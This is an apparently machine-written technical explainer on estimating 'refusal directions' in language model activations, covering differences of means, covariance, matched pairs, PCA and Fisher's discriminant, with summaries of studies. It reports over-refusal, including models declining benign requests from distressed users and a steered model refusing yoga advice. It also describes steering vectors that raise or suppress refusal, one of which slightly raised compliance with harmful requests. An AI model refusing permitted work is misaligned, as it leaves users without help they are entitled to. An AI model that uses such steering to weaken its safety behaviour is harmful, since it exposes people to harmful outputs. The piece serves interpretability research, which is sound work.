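# Estimating the internal structure behind a safety behavior: differences between conditions or variation within them

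## Two sources of variation in a model's activations

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Much of the work on language models concerns safety behaviors, which developers train into a model so that it does less harm. Researchers often study refusal. A chat model usually declines a request for help with identity theft but answers a question about the health benefits of yoga. Researchers record the model's internal numbers on many texts to find what differs inside it between the two cases.

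A model's activations differ on average between harmful and harmless requests. They also vary within each group, and sometimes between two runs of the same request. Either kind of variation can be used to estimate what produces refusal, but the two may give different answers. Neuroscientists have debated a similar distinction since the 1990s, when recording many neurons at once became common. Their vocabulary also applies to language models, although the source of a model's randomness is a large complication.

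### Activations, features, probes and steering

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long. That vector is the activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, whose method several later studies of refusal follow, describe the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some details, as

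x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

where xᵢ is the activation at token position i. Attn is attention, the component that moves information between tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Attention at position i reads only positions 1 to i. An activation therefore depends on its own token and the ones before it, and nothing later in the text can change it.

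Chat software wraps each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The last token of the prompt is therefore the same for every request, but its activation differs because attention has carried information about the request to that position. Studies of refusal often measure activations there, and the choice of position affects the results. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmful instructions that the model accepted tended to cluster with other harmful instructions at the first position and with other accepted instructions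 at the second.

A feature is a direction or single unit in activation space that tracks some property of the text or of the model's upcoming behavior. For a direction w, the feature's value on activation x is the dot product w·x. A harmfulness feature, for example, would take high values on requests for weapons and low values on requests for recipes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict something. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would get a mathematics or coding problem right. The weights of a linear probe form a direction, called the readout direction. Probes add little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

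Steering means adding a vector, called a steering direction, to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behavior. Arditi and colleagues took the average activation on harmful prompts, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and added the result at one layer while the model processed harmless requests. The model then refused them. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Readout directions and steering directions are vectors in the same space, and it is easy to confuse them.

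### Splitting the variation in two

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance matrix of an activation vector contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) gives a toy example with 800 made-up two-dimensional activations. The variances are 0.95 and 3.43 and the covariance is −0.88, so the cloud of points is longer along the second coordinate and tilts downward.

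Now suppose each activation x comes with a condition c, which is whatever the experimenter holds fixed. It might be a class of prompts, such as "harmful", or it might be one exact prompt. The law of total covariance splits the covariance matrix exactly:

Cov(x) = E[Cov(x | c)] + Cov(E[x | c])

The within-condition term, E[Cov(x | c)], usually written Σ, is the covariance of activations around their own condition's average, averaged over conditions. The between-condition term, Cov(E[x | c]), is the covariance after every activation is replaced by its condition's average.

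To prove this, we write x as its condition's average plus a residual. The residuals average to zero inside every condition, so they cannot covary with the condition averages, and the cross terms vanish. The result holds whenever the covariances exist, even if the distributions aren't bell-shaped or the models aren't linear.

With two equally common conditions the between-condition term takes a very simple form. Let δ be the difference of means, the average activation in one condition minus the average in the other. Then

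Cov(E[x | c]) = δδᵀ / 4

so this term contains one direction, δ, and nothing else. The within-condition term can be far richer. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, δ has 4,096 numbers and Σ has about 8.4 million distinct ones. Real activations do not spread evenly over all the available directions, though. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured activations over many texts at the template token where the prompt hands over to the reply, and found that they occupied only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in each of four models. Tokens inside the text gave values above 33.

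### Signal correlation and noise correlation

A neuron's response varies even when an animal sees the same picture again, so two neurons can be correlated in two senses. *The Sign Rule and Beyond* (Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown, 2014) gives the standard definitions. Signal correlation is the correlation between two neurons' average responses as the stimulus changes. Noise correlation is the correlation between their responses over repeats of one stimulus.

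Suppose an experimenter shows an animal two stimuli, four times each, and counts the spikes of neurons A and B.

| Showing | Stimulus 1: A, B | Stimulus 2: A, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12, 8 | 18, 12 |
| 2 | 8, 12 | 14, 16 |
| 3 | 11, 11 | 17, 15 |
| 4 | 9, 9 | 15, 13 |
| Average | 10, 10 | 16, 14 |

Both neurons fire more to stimulus 2, so the signal correlation is +1. Within either column, they tend to move in opposite directions. Each neuron's variance there is 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so the noise correlation is −0.6. Pooling all eight showings gives a covariance of 4.5 and a correlation of about +0.52. By the law of total covariance, the 4.5 is the sum of −1.5 within stimuli and 6 between them. The pooled correlation describes neither source of variation, and here it has the opposite sign from the noise correlation.

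The signal correlation of exactly +1 is an artifact of having two stimuli, because two points always lie on a line. Real experiments use more stimuli. Montijn, Vinck and Pennartz (2014), in *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, showed mice gratings moving in eight directions, ten times each. Their signal correlation is the correlation between two neurons' average responses to the eight directions. For noise correlation, they correlated the two neurons' responses over the ten repeats of each direction, then averaged the eight results. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* uses 72 gratings, subtracts each grating's average response, and correlates all the remaining variation together. A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts has only two conditions, like the toy example, so any two features whose averages differ between the classes will have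 a signal correlation of +1 or −1.

The word "noise" misleadingly suggests something to average away. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) describes a proposal that noise correlations reflect the brain's uncertainty. Under this proposal, when an image fits two interpretations, neurons that represent one should be less active when neurons that represent the other are more active, because evidence for one interpretation counts against the other. Noise correlations can also help or hurt a decoder, depending on their pattern.

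### What "within a condition" means for a language model

Even in neuroscience, "the same stimulus" can mean that all of the stimulus is fixed or only part of it. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) divides a stimulus into the part that matters for the task and the rest, called nuisance variables. If the task is to judge an edge's orientation, whether the edge runs from black to white or white to black is a nuisance variable. An experimenter can fix the orientation and let the nuisance variables vary, or fix everything. Yang and colleagues use "noise correlation" only when everything about the stimulus is fixed, and call the correlation that nuisance variables produce "nuisance correlation". Signal and noise correlation are then the two ends of a spectrum defined by how much of the stimulus is fixed.

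Language model research has the same spectrum, but the phrase "within-condition" covers most of it without distinction.

The loosest version fixes only the class of prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), which is typical of current practice, uses 450 harmful prompts from one public collection and 450 harmless ones from another. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) estimates a covariance matrix for each class from 100 different sentences. No text repeats in these designs. One harmful prompt may be about explosives and another about a defamatory article, and they also differ in length, grammar and tone. The covariance within a class mostly reflects these differences in the input, so its counterpart in neuroscience is nuisance correlation.

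Such variation can still carry information about the class. Yang and colleagues give the example of a simple model neuron that responds positively to an edge and negatively to the same edge with black and white reversed. Its average response is zero at every orientation, but the variance of its responses depends on the orientation, so orientation can be inferred from the variance but not from the mean. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* tests for the same possibility in language models by comparing the shapes of two classes' activation clouds as well as their centers.

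A tighter version fixes the request and varies the wording. Paraphrases hold the meaning still, more or less, so what remains is the effect of phrasing. That effect has a structure of its own. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) examines models that embed images and captions in a common space. It swaps a caption opening such as "a photo of a" for alternatives like "an image of", with 400 templates across the class names of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The resulting shifts were strongly correlated across the coordinates of the embedding. These are caption embeddings and not the activations of a chat model, but they are a warning against treating rewording as a source of independent jitter. (A matched pair is the reverse design: two prompts that share everything except the property under study.)

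The tightest version fixes every token of the prompt and samples several continuations, called rollouts. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this for 1,946 prompts on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They sampled five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four chat models at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across these runs. Part of that variation comes from mixing temperatures, since the range was 13% to 24% when the temperature was fixed at 1.0 and only the seed changed.

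Only rollouts of one exact prompt match the repeated trials of neuroscience. Applying the law of total covariance twice shows how the levels nest:

Cov(x) = E[Cov(x | prompt)] + E[Cov(m_prompt | class)] + Cov(m_class)

Here m_prompt is the average activation over rollouts of one prompt, and m_class is the average over a class. Suppose a feature, measured at the tenth token of the reply, has a variance of 1 across rollouts of the same prompt, 6 across prompts in the same class, and 9 between classes. The "within-class variance" is then 7, and six sevenths of it comes from differences between prompts. Sampling paraphrases of each prompt as well would let a researcher split the 6 into a part due to wording and a part due to what the user wants.

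### Where the randomness begins

To produce a rollout, the model processes the prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Only the draw is random by design. The model processes a fixed text with ordinary arithmetic, so the same text gives the same activations.

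Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the sampled tokens cannot change the prompt's activations. If a researcher runs one prompt a thousand times and records the activation at the last prompt token, the vector will be the same every time. The covariance across rollouts at that position is therefore a zero matrix, and the first term of the nested formula is zero.

Rounding can cause small differences in activations even when the prompt is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits. On a shared server, that order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Horace He and colleagues requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking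 the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 were identical.

The effect on activations at the prompt is close to zero. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that in 32-bit arithmetic, the prompt activations of two model families were bit-identical across batch sizes. Over its wider set of comparisons, 0.076% of probe verdicts changed at the prompt. Where the generated tokens had diverged, 12.9% changed, because the probe was applied to different text.

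Variation across rollouts therefore begins with the first sampled token. After that, activations differ between rollouts because the model is processing different text, but the prompt and the tokens so far still fully determine them. In an animal, the leftover variation has sources nobody controls, and Yang and colleagues list attention, motivation and wandering thoughts among them. In a language model, the sampled tokens are the only source of this variation, and an experimenter can record and replay them.

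This affects what an activation at the end of the prompt can reveal about refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a chat model without a chain of thought cannot deliberate before replying, because its first tokens are already part of the reply. They conclude that the decision to refuse must occur at the boundary between prompt and response. Larsen's flips show that the prompt does not always determine whether the model refuses. The activation sets the probability of refusal, and for a borderline prompt, sampling determines the outcome. If a prompt leads to refusal 70% of the time, the activation at its last token can encode that probability but not which rollouts will refuse.

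A probe at that position therefore learns entirely from differences between prompts. For one of their targets, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran each problem 50 times on their smaller models and 5 times on a larger one, then trained the probe to predict the success rate from a single activation per problem. Such probes can work well. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) finds that the final input token often holds enough information to predict how the model will behave. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. Whether the model would refuse or comply was hard to predict at most of these positions, but became much easier just before the end of the input.

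### Four uses for an estimate

People who estimate a "refusal direction" want it for different things, and the standard of success changes with the purpose.

The most modest aim is to describe how activations on harmful prompts differ, on average, from activations on harmless ones. For the prompts in the sample, the difference of means is this average difference by definition.

Prediction also requires a readout direction that classifies new cases correctly, but the model itself need not use the information. On competition mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict from the model's activations how hard human students find a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true ranking) better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64).

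Changing the behavior requires a steering direction, which is tested by what the model does after the intervention. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) first used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, based on activations from before it generated any text. It then used steering vectors built from the same activations to test whether the signal was causal or merely predictive. Control vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions. Even when an intervention succeeds, it can be unclear what it changed. Zhao and colleagues could make models refuse harmless requests by steering along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction. When they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed the answer, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

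The most demanding use is mapping how features depend on one another, for example whether refusal depends on the model's representation of harm or on its wider representation of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in one model, OLMo-3, by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests and measuring how much of the refusal response followed. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions he had identified. Although a correlation between two features is much easier to obtain than a swap, it is much harder to interpret. A harmfulness feature and a refusal feature may rise together because one influences the other, or because both respond to the word "bomb". Comparing only harmful prompts does not rule out the second possibility, since some of them contain the word and others do not.

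## What a difference between conditions estimates

The difference of means, δ, is a very common estimate of a refusal direction and the easiest to compute. Its meaning depends entirely on how the two sets of prompts being compared differ.

### From two sets of prompts to one vector

The researcher chooses two sets of prompts, say N harmful and N harmless ones, and then a layer and a token position. The model processes each prompt once. The researcher records the activation at the chosen layer and position, averages within each set, and subtracts:

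δ = (1/N) Σ x(harmful) − (1/N) Σ x(harmless)

The direction of δ is the line along which the two averages differ, and its length is how far apart they are.

Refusal research adopted this procedure from Arditi and colleagues. They used 128 harmful instructions from four public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They computed a vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction, rather than fixing a layer and position in advance. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behavior little. They found that a single direction estimated this way mediated refusal in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

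The evidence that the chosen vector is related to refusal comes from the behavioral test used to select it. Averaging alone could not provide this evidence, because all 160 vectors are correct differences of means.

### Topic, wording and length

δ includes the effect of every property on which the two sets differ on average. If the harmful prompts average 20 words and the harmless ones 12, δ includes whatever eight extra words do to an activation. The same goes for topic, grammar and tone.

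In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace looked at how much wording alone can contribute to a difference between conditions. They computed differences of means between harmful prompts in seven categories and prompts from Alpaca, at 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B running from the start of training to the finished chat model. They scored each vector by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher value along the vector than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The scores were already around 0.9 or higher near random initialization, when the network could not have learned anything about harm. Different words produce different activations even in an untrained network, which probably explains the high scores.

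They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary. Early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the finished model's scores stayed high, so by the end of training the vectors did generalize beyond shared words. They also compared harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure, and the near-random checkpoint scored close to chance. When the harmless versions were also phrased differently, early scores were high again. This is an exploratory report on one model, but it gives good reason to distrust a high score on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

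A confound can also come from the model's behavior. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147, all about events after its training data ended, and answered 402 wrongly. Nearly all the questions about such events name a year, so a contrast between refusals and wrong answers is partly a contrast between recent dates and older ones.

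Kazei dealt with this in two ways. One was to compare refusals only with wrong answers to questions from the same period. The other was to train classifiers on the question alone, using its words, year, length and topic, and to credit the activations only with accuracy beyond the best of these. On that measure the activations added 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B they added 2.2, which was within the variation between test splits. (The probe's direction lay 63° from the difference of means, since a probe also takes within-condition covariance into account.)

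Some researchers try to clean δ after computing it. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They kept only the features whose averages differed most between the two sets, then recomputed δ. On Llama-3.1-8B, they tested steering on six behaviors with 50 prompts each and measured the rise in the share of outputs that matched the target. With the best of four settings, filtering increased that rise from 16 to 26 points for sycophancy and from 14 to 18 for corrigibility, but reduced it from 34 to 32 for refusal. Each prompt accounts for two points, and picking the best of four settings inflates the results, so the gains are modest. Because the method ranks features by how much they differ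 between the sets, it removes small accidental differences but keeps a large confound.

### Perceived harm and the decision to refuse

Controlling the wording better does not remove the most awkward confound. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the usual contrast between them changes both whether the model represents the request as harmful and whether it is about to refuse.

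Suppose harmfulness adds a vector h to the average activation and an upcoming refusal adds a vector r. If the model refuses a fraction p of the harmful prompts and q of the harmless ones, then

δ = h + (p − q) r

With refusal rates of 98% and 3%, δ = h + 0.95r. Collecting more prompts makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't help separate h from 0.95r.

Separating them takes prompts on which the model does the unusual thing. Here is a toy example in which the first coordinate tracks harm and the second tracks refusal:

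| | Model refuses | Model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Harmless request | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

The usual contrast subtracts the bottom right cell from the top left and gives (3, 2). Subtracting within a column gives (3, 0), the effect of harm with behavior held fixed. Subtracting within a row gives (0, 2), the effect of refusal with harmfulness held fixed. In real data the two row differences may be unequal, which would mean that harm and refusal interact and the additive formula is only an approximation.

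Zhao and colleagues used these four cells to show, as described earlier, that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. They averaged the activations in each of the two ordinary cells, refused harmful and accepted harmless, and then checked which average the prompts in the two unusual cells were closer to. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions (1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular). Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues took their two vectors from different token positions, so some of the difference between the directions may come from position rather than meaning. The difference also varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and that a similar structure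 appeared in five model families.

The mix of topics in the harmful set also affects the two parts differently. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harmful set of mostly cybercrime requests, for example, would then give a δ whose harm component is specific to cybercrime.

It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. In the test that asked models whether a request could cause harm, Zhao and colleagues counted the answer "No" as refusal. A reader of their post objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question, and that real refusal means declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction's name describes what it does, and that it may work at a shallow level by making models produce words of refusal. They left open whether models represent the more abstract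 idea of declining.

Two cells of the four-cell design are hard to fill with typical prompts. Harmless requests that a model refuses probably look alarming in some way, and harmful requests that it answers are probably milder or more indirect than other harmful requests. Filling these cells can therefore bring back the differences in topic and wording that the researcher wanted to avoid.

### Matched pairs

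When the researcher writes the prompts, matched pairs can hold topic and wording nearly fixed. They also reduce random error. Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the within-condition covariances of the two classes, and let C be the covariance between the members of a pair. The difference between two independent activations has covariance Σ₊ + Σ₋. Within a pair, whatever the two members share cancels in the subtraction, which removes C and its transpose. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, give the expected squared error of the estimated δ in both cases:

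independent sets: tr(Σ₊ + Σ₋) / N

matched pairs: tr(Σ₊ + Σ₋ − 2C) / N

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, so the formulas sum the errors over all coordinates. If every coordinate has a variance of 1 in both classes and a correlation of 0.8 between pair members, the error per coordinate is 2/N for independent sets and 0.4/N for pairs. One hundred pairs then give the same error as 500 unmatched prompts per class.

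The reduction in error from pairing matters because activations have many coordinates. With 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, 128 prompts per class and a true δ of length 10, independent sets would give an expected squared error of 64. The error vector would be about 8 long, and the estimate would have a cosine of roughly 0.78 with the true direction. Pairs would reduce the expected squared error to 12.8 and raise the cosine to about 0.94.

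The average of N paired differences is exactly the same vector as the difference between the two averages, so any gain from pairing comes from choosing prompts that share their irrelevant variation. There is no gain if the activations of the two prompts in a pair are uncorrelated. Rewordings of one request do not count as independent pairs, and Miao and colleagues take N to be the number of distinct base requests.

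Pairing does not remove a confound that accompanies the property in every pair. If each harmful prompt is two words longer than its partner, the extra length adds about the same vector to every difference. The average difference then quickly converges to the effect of harm plus the effect of two extra words.

### Two kinds of refusal in matched quadruples

Models also refuse when they lack the information to answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether this kind of refusal shares a direction with refusal on safety grounds. They built 213 sets of four prompts. In one set, the prompts are requests for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a named person in the user's building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. The model should refuse to give the character's number because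 it doesn't exist and the neighbor's because it is private. The other two prompts are controls, which the model should answer.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts, and automated checks reduced these to 269 complete quadruples. Son and colleagues kept the 213 on which all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The six models were the released versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each that the team trained further on both kinds of refusal.

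For each kind of refusal, they averaged the 213 differences in activations between the refusal prompts and their controls at the last prompt token. The cosine between the two average vectors was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they agreed best. Shared templates are unlikely to explain this similarity, because each subtraction removes what a prompt has in common with its control. The two refusal prompts' activations were also less similar to each other than the two controls' (0.898 against 0.938 in the released Llama). The cosines were 0.78 and 0.72 in two newer models, and 0.76 in one of those models on a separate set of 125 matched examples.

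The design also helps separate refusal from harm. In the safety pairs the two still coincide perfectly, because the filter kept only harmful prompts that every model refused and harmless ones that every model answered. In the knowledge pairs, the model refuses even though answering would harm nobody. The component that both vectors share is therefore a better candidate for refusal itself than either vector alone. Son and colleagues found that this shared direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely in the further-trained Llama, and "yes" and "sure" less likely.

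They also split each vector, scaled to length 1, into a part along the shared direction and a remainder specific to its type. The shared parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainders 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths must equal √((1+c)/2) and √((1−c)/2), where c is the cosine, so they add no information beyond the cosine itself. The two remainders are also equal in length and opposite by construction, so the "knowledge-specific" and "safety-specific" directions lie on the same line.

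Son and colleagues trained probes on each kind of refusal and found an asymmetry that a cosine can't show, because a cosine is symmetric. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls were 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge pairs. Probes trained on the knowledge pairs were only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies more heavily on the shared component.

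Another possible explanation is that the knowledge probes track how familiar a name is. The instructions for writing the knowledge controls specified widely known entities, so the knowledge pairs tend to contrast invented names with famous ones. A probe could do very well on those pairs using familiarity alone (the knowledge probes were 95% to 96% accurate on their own type), but familiarity would be little help in telling a neighbor from a management office. Familiarity may well be how the model works out that it cannot answer, in which case it is part of the mechanism. The pairs cannot show whether it is, because familiarity and refusal change together in nearly all of them.

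Finally, they added each direction to the activations on control prompts and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot". They used random vectors as controls. Both directions raised the refusal rate on both kinds of control prompt in the further-trained Llama and Qwen, and the effect grew almost steadily up to the largest strength they tried. The effect was largest in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smallest in Gemma. Adding a type-specific remainder shifted the stated reason for refusing toward missing information in one case and toward safety in the other. They illustrate this shift with one matched pair of prompts, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

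### Distress and over-refusal

Miao and colleagues kept the wording of each request identical across conditions. They took 512 requests, half benign and half harmful, from four public benchmarks and put either a calm or a distressed opening before each. One of the 48 pairs of openings was "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." and "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed." A human rater and GPT-4o together scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher on a five-point distress scale. The researchers used half of the requests for estimation and half for testing.

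User distress made the models refuse more benign requests. The refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 21.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.7% to 22.9% on Qwen3-8B. For example, Llama told a calm user how to write a story resembling a deception, but declined and suggested a mental health professional when the user was distressed. Both models still refused nearly all harmful requests.

They trained a probe on calm requests to separate refusals from answers, then measured how far distress moved activations along the probe's direction. Benign requests moved toward refusal by 0.16 standard deviations on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen, while harmful requests hardly moved (−0.04 and +0.01). These shifts are similar in the two models, but distress roughly doubled the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word as the first token on Llama and multiplied them by about 25 on Qwen. So the probe's direction probably misses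 much of what distress does to Qwen.

Miao and colleagues therefore expanded from the direction to 32 sparse autoencoder features aligned with it. They averaged the paired changes in these features, converted the result back into a vector, and subtracted it from the activations on distressed requests. These features accounted for 30.2% of the average shift along the refusal direction on Llama and 59.0% on Qwen.

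| Benign requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm opening | 18.23% | 5.73% |
| Distressed opening | 21.35% | 22.92% |
| Distressed, shift from random features subtracted | 21.35% | 21.35% |
| Distressed, estimated shift subtracted | 20.83% | 18.75% |
| Distressed, amplified shift subtracted | 7.29% | 7.29% |

At its measured size, the vector had a modest effect on Qwen. On Llama, the change of 0.52 points corresponds to one request. The large effects came from multiplying the vector by 20 on Llama and by 10 on Qwen. Given the shares above, both amplified vectors are about six times the whole average shift along the refusal direction. Miao and colleagues warn against reading these results as exactly cancelling a natural shift.

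The side effects also differ. On Llama, the amplified vector cut refusals of calm benign requests from 18.2% to 4.2%, so it made the model refuse less in general rather than specifically undoing distress. On Qwen, that refusal rate barely changed, from 5.7% to 6.3%, which fits much better with the intended interpretation that the vector undoes distress. But Qwen's rate of helping with harmful requests under distress rose from 0.5% to 2.1%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Llama's MMLU score rose slightly.

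On Llama, Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the whole average difference between distressed and calm versions, without restricting it to the refusal features. Benign refusals fell to 1.6%, but the MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. Because both versions in a pair made the same request, the average difference contained everything that a distressed opening does to an activation, including effects unrelated to refusal.

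When the distress was woven into the request instead of placed before it, the models more often failed by offering sympathy without answering. The amplified vector barely reduced these responses on Llama, from 34 to 33 of 124, and reduced them from 36 to 31 on Qwen.

### Averaging the differences or taking their principal components

With matched pairs, a researcher has N difference vectors d₁, …, d_N. A common alternative to averaging them is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors is most spread out. This direction can be perpendicular to the average difference.

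Write d̄ for the average difference and S for the covariance of the differences around it. If the researcher does not subtract the average first, PCA finds the top direction of

(1/N) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = d̄d̄ᵀ + S

This is close to d̄ when the average is large compared with the spread. If the researcher subtracts the average first, as standard PCA does, only S remains, and the result describes how the differences vary across pairs.

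Suppose the differences for four pairs are (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0). The mean squared value is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), with or without centering. If the differences were (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), PCA without centering would give (1, 0), the same direction as the average, while centered PCA would still give (0, 1). The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher must decide separately which end means "more refusal".

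Whether the second coordinate should cancel in the average depends on what it tracks. If it tracks length, and the harmful prompt is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, averaging correctly removes it, whereas PCA would return a direction for length. But averaging hides a real effect if the coordinate tracks something the model does in opposite ways for two kinds of request.

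In the quadruples of Son and colleagues, averaging the knowledge and safety vectors, each scaled to length 1, leaves only their shared direction, because the remainders are equal and opposite. With a cosine of 0.75 between the vectors, each remainder would have a length of 0.35, which is not negligible, yet a researcher who pooled both kinds of refusal into one contrast would find no trace of it in the average. Averaging would lose less in the distress experiment. Equal numbers of benign and harmful requests would give average shifts of +0.06 on Llama and +0.11 on Qwen, about half or less of the shift for benign requests alone.

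When the researcher knows the kinds in advance, the simplest remedy is to compute a separate δ for each and compare them. Otherwise, it is worth checking the spread of the individual differences before averaging them, since a large S along some direction means that the differences vary widely from pair to pair in that direction. Even when the differences are consistent across pairs, δ is only one vector per contrast, so it can't show how one feature depends on another.

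## How within-condition covariance changes the best readout

The best weights for telling harmful requests from harmless ones depend on the within-condition covariance Σ as well as on δ, the difference between the classes' averages on each coordinate. Coordinates vary together within a class, and a classifier can often subtract some of that shared variation. Weighting each coordinate by its entry in δ doesn't account for this. The conditions here are classes of prompts, so Σ mostly describes how prompts in the same class differ from one another.

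### Fisher's linear discriminant

A readout direction w turns each activation x into a score, w·x. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·δ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the w that makes the difference large relative to the variance:

J(w) = (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

(wᵀΣw) δ = (w·δ) Σw

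so Σw must be a multiple of δ. If Σ has an inverse, the solution is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

and substituting it back into J gives the separability

D = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

√D is the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. Using δ as the readout gives J(δ) = (δᵀδ)² / (δᵀΣδ), which is never larger than D.

We can convert D into an error rate if we assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and are equally common. The best threshold is then halfway between the two average scores, as *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes, and the error rate is Φ(−√D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 4, the average scores are two standard deviations apart and the classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. Under these assumptions, no other classifier does better, even a nonlinear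 one.

### Two correlated features

Suppose the first feature tracks how harmful a request is and the second tracks alarming words. Harmless requests average 0 on both, and harmful requests average 2 and 1, so δ = (2, 1). Both features have variance 1 within each class, and their within-class correlation is ρ. Then

Σ⁻¹δ ∝ (2 − ρ, 1 − 2ρ)

D = (5 − 4ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

J(δ) = 25 / (5 + 4ρ)

| ρ | Best readout, up to scale | D | Error | J(δ) | Error along δ |
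| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.6 | (2.6, 2.2) | 11.56 | 4.5% | 9.62 | 6.1% |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 5.00 | 13.2% | 5.00 | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 4.00 | 15.9% | 3.57 | 17.2% |
| 0.6 | (1.4, −0.2) | 4.06 | 15.7% | 3.38 | 17.9% |
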